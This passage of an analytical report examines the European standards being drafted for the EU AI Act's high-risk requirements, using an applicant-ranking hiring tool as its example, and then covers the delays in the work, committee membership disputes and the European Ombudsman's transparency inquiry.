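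A hiring tool that reads applications and ranks the applicants is high-risk under the AI Act, which lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates among its high-risk uses. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, but never those that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal characteristics is profiling. Under Article 8, the tool must therefore meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) likewise listed logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness together as obligations for these systems.

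Each of the five parts is relevant to this tool:

- **Logging:** The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the person is unaware of it. An applicant may never learn that the tool ranked her unfairly, and by the time anyone finds out, the job will have gone to someone else. The company may therefore have to keep its logs for a long time.
- **Transparency:** The employer needs to know what a score means and for which applicants the tool is less reliable.
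- **Human oversight:** Recruiters must be able to disregard the ranking. The company also has to consider whether they will simply interview the top ten.
- **Accuracy:** The company has to choose a metric and declare the result. If it measures agreement with past hiring decisions, the tool could score well by repeating old prejudices.
- **Robustness:** An applicant's rank should not change much because she saved the same CV in another file format.

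The company would need every part to have a presumption of conformity on all five subjects. It could ignore the clauses on remote biometric identification, but it could do that in a single standard too. It could also skip a part, such as the one on accuracy, and defend its own method. A single standard would also allow this, because Article 40 grants the presumption to systems that follow only parts of a harmonised standard, to the extent that those parts cover the requirements.

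The parts are also less independent than Panai suggests. The logging draft relies on three other standards, and the human oversight draft has a clause on integration with risk management. The five parts cover only half of the subjects in the Commission's request, so the company would still need standards or its own solutions for the rest. It may also pay more for separate documents, since DIN charges at least €105.20 for the human oversight draft alone.

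Panai's argument works better for companies that do not have to meet all the requirements. The maker of a logging component for other firms' AI systems might need only Part 1. A company whose product is not high-risk could adopt one part voluntarily, although it would have no duty to prove conformity with Articles 12 to 15.

Separate parts help the hiring company mainly because the Commission can cite the logging part as soon as it is finished and passes the assessment, even if the accuracy part is still a working draft. The company would then have a presumption of conformity for its logs while it continued to justify its accuracy tests on its own.

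## Delays, participation and what Panai has said about them

Separate parts help companies only if the standards are ready before the obligations take effect. JTC 21 has missed several delivery dates since 2024, and in 2026 the EU postponed the obligations.

### How the deadlines moved

The Commission's first request set April 2025 as the delivery date. That month, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews that the work would "extend into 2026", Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. Kroet gave the original target as August 2025, the date later printed in M/613.

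That September, JTC 21 chair Hallensleben (2025) said in *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* that he expected most Public Enquiries to start between November 2025 and February 2026. His slides gave August 2026, followed by a question mark, as the date when the high-risk requirements would apply. ETUC reported that on 19 November the Commission proposed linking that date to the availability of harmonised standards and other support tools.

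The first enquiry on a requested standard, WG2's draft on quality management, then failed. Too few national standards bodies supported it, whether counted by number or by weighted population. The draft drew 1,288 comments, and the experts scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to discuss requests to reconsider the editor's answers. According to ETUC, the drafts on datasets and bias were not due to reach the Commission until 15 June, so most of the enquiries in Hallensleben's timetable started late.

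The European Parliament adopted its position on amending the AI Act on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as hiring, and by a year, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even the new dates may be tight for WG4. The quality management standard took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to its citation, including the rework after the failed vote. If the transparency draft goes to enquiry in January 2027 and then takes as long, the Commission would cite it around the start of 2028, slightly too late for the maker of a hiring tool. It could be faster if the draft passes its first vote. The parts on accuracy and robustness don't have a public enquiry date yet.

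### Why the standards are late

At JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. There is some evidence for this. ETUC's December newsletter asked for more contributions to the standard on datasets. An officer in a national AI committee told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, for *Bias baked in*, that about twenty people on the committee followed the work and at most five wrote standards.

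The Commission's explanation leaves out its own part in the timetable. It requested the standards before the AI Act was final, and the experts had the final text for only about eight months before the original deadline. Its reviews also created work. For example, WG5 had to rewrite the cybersecurity draft comprehensively after Commission officials examined it. Reviewing the draft early may still have saved time overall, because the Commission would otherwise have found the same faults at the end and refused to cite the standard.

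Hallensleben put more emphasis on disagreement. His slides list different interpretations of the Act and of what a standard needs before the Commission can cite it. They also mention attempts to renegotiate the Act through the standards, and unnamed stakeholders who put their own interests above the need to compromise. Other items are technical, such as writing standards at the frontier of research and reconciling the approaches of safety and security experts.

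Both explanations could be true, but the volume of objections suggests that more authors alone would not have solved the problem. The risk management draft drew more than 400 requests to reconsider the editor's answers even before its Public Enquiry. Hallensleben also regards consensus among stakeholders as a product of standardisation, alongside the documents, which would mean that some of the time spent arguing was necessary.

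One dispute was over whether Europe should use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, for quality management. An expert active in both JTC 21 and SC 42 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had pushed for this. The organisation says the dispute delayed the start of work on the European standard by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that large companies caused such delays on purpose, to keep the work at the international level. The article gives no direct evidence of intent, and a company that already follows an international standard has an obvious reason to promote it other than delay.

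### The Technical Boards' measures

On 30 September 2025, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC paused new projects outside the Commission's request, which mainly freed up experts' time. Between 14 and 16 October, they adopted a more controversial package of measures intended to make the standards available by the end of 2026.

Under this package, a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the responsible working groups "for information and final comments". CEN-CENELEC's announcement did not name the six drafts, so it is unclear whether the group took over any writing from Panai's WG4.

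The package also allowed publication without a Formal Vote after a successful enquiry. Skipping that vote is an existing option, but here it came with the unusual condition that JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

Suppose a consumer organisation notices during the enquiry that a draft doesn't require a provider to test whether reviewers over-rely on its system. Under the October package, the committee could publish the standard without the test and add it in a second edition. If the Commission cited the first edition in the meantime, companies could gain a presumption of conformity without doing the test. The Commission might catch the gap in its assessment, but the organisation could not rely on that.

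The package also gave national standards bodies more reason to reject a draft they would usually approve with comments, if approval means that their comments have to wait. It is unknown whether this contributed to the failed vote on quality management.

Experts objected to the way the work was being run, but the public record contains little detail. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, a post on the AI Standards Hub, Smith describes "heated debates" among the hundreds of experts about working methods, participation rules and governance. He attributes them to the tension between meeting the August 2026 deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. He does not set out the objections or say who made them.

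CEN-CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. It said it had consulted the four organisations with a special role under EU law, that working groups would still see each draft, and that anyone could comment during the enquiry. This defence addresses the concern that a few people would write the standards in secret. It is less convincing about the working groups' influence, because a group that receives a nearly finished text can change less than one that writes it. Choosing people who were already active also favours organisations that can pay staff to attend meetings.

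The case for the package has weakened since then. It rested on an urgent demand for standards, and companies now have until at least December 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules.

### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published its own count of 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
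| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Most of these firms had only one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and added others described as members in posts or speaker profiles. They could not confirm every membership. They saw no reason to expect some members to report their membership more readily than others. But consultants may well do so more than civil servants, who have little to gain from it, because advertising a seat on the committee can attract clients.

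In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), sent that same month, the European Commission said that more than 200 experts were registered and agreed that most came from industry. It considered this partly inherent in technical standards. It also pointed out that far more civil society experts were taking part than in other product safety work.

JTC 21's inclusiveness task group ran a survey in spring 2025. Of the 195 eligible people, 146 (75%) responded, but ETUC warned that the sample might not be representative. Citing the results, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict what it had written a year earlier.

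The two counts may conflict largely because they classify consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies, while a self-employed consultant could have ticked "independent" in the survey. If consultancies aren't counted as companies, the companies' share of the 143 people falls to 38%, and everyone else makes up a majority. The survey also can't prove a majority in the whole committee, because just over half of the 146 respondents is only about 38% of the 195 eligible people, and nobody knows whom the other 49 represent.

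A headcount says little about influence in any case. Consensus in a working group depends on who attends, how well prepared they are and who speaks. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in AI standardisation, and several described how large companies gain an advantage:

- One expert had seen people from seven countries support the same opinion, and later found that they all had the same line manager.
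- Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen employees of one company defend each other's comments while representing different countries.
- Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that companies offer their internal policies as a starting point when a draft is still an empty page.
- Someone from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to the documents.

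The campaign group chose these interviewees, and some spoke anonymously, so their accounts can't show how common such behaviour is. But JTC 21's chair agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups. Civil society experts also told the campaign group that they were active in the working groups and improved the protection of fundamental rights.

Companies are also strongly represented in the national committees, which matters because only national standards bodies vote. The organisation classed more than half of the members of the AI committee at AFNOR, the French standards body, as industry and only 4% as civil society. In the British committee, 2 of 89 members came from civil society.

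Public money offsets part of the difference in resources. According to the European Commission, the EU provides an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC for consumers, €833,000 to ECOS for the environment and €366,000 to ETUC for workers. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These sums cover all their standards work, so only a fraction can go to AI.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model.

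European Ombudsman Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards or for how the standards bodies produce them. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor this work in detail.

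In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that duty but rejected the expert-group rules. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good argument against banning people with an interest in the outcome, but a weaker one against naming their employers, since an engineer from an AI company could still take part if the public knew where she worked.

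The Commission explained that the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Besides publishing the existing membership list, CEN and CENELEC would have to collect and publish information about the experts' employers and clients.

Anjinho was not fully satisfied, and in a letter dated 30 April 2026 she asked for a meeting about whether the Commission could legally require more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She noted that the Court had recognised a public interest in access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

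In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but made suggestions on transparency. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced the outcome as a request to the Commission (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Ombudsman suggestions are not legally binding, and the Commission had apparently not responded publicly by early December 2026.

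### What Panai has said

Panai does not seem to have given a press interview about the delay or about who takes part in JTC 21. He may have discussed them in talks or posts, including in French or Italian. His known statements come mainly from his fellowship proposals on StandICT.eu. Applicants write these proposals to get funding, so they tend to emphasise the benefits of the work.

His main argument about small firms is that separate standards would lower their compliance costs. Much of the criticism of JTC 21, however, concerns the cost of taking part in writing the standards. Shrishak told Corporate Europe Observatory that a small German company may send one person to the German standards body, while Google can send people to several countries. A small firm might save money by buying only the part it needs, but still have had no say in its requirements.

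Panai also presents the trustworthiness framework as a shared benchmark for regulators and civil society. A common text would make it easier for a trade union and a supervisory authority to discuss the same hiring tool, but meeting a benchmark for procedures would not show that the tool is fair. Shrishak warned that a company could follow every required step on bias and still cause harm, and Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards focusing on process tend to make it harder to enforce an outcome.

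Panai claims that the European drafts can give Europe influence over international work in SC 42. The nudging standard he edits partly supports this, since it started in JTC 21, although SC 42 then narrowed the standard's scope. On logging, most of the influence goes from SC 42 to JTC 21.

According to Dornier, the organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms in JTC 21 do not automatically have access to SC 42, and joining would require twice the resources. If more of the important decisions move to SC 42, Europe as a whole could gain influence while these groups lose some.

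Panai and Massimo Dell'Utri co-supervised Alessio Tartaro's doctoral thesis on these questions at the University of Sassari. *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation* examines the role and limitations of harmonised standards in EU legislation on AI. Tartaro also edited the standard on AI ethicists in WG4, so he and Panai know each other's work well, but the thesis presents Tartaro's views, which Panai may not share.

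Panai is a consultant, and StandICT.eu has supported his standards work through six fellowships. The European Commission says the programme funds experts in need and is one of its measures to make participation more diverse. Someone with this background could count as a consultant in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures and as an independent expert in JTC 21's survey. Neither source publishes the names behind its totals, so it is unknown whether either included Panai or how it classified him.
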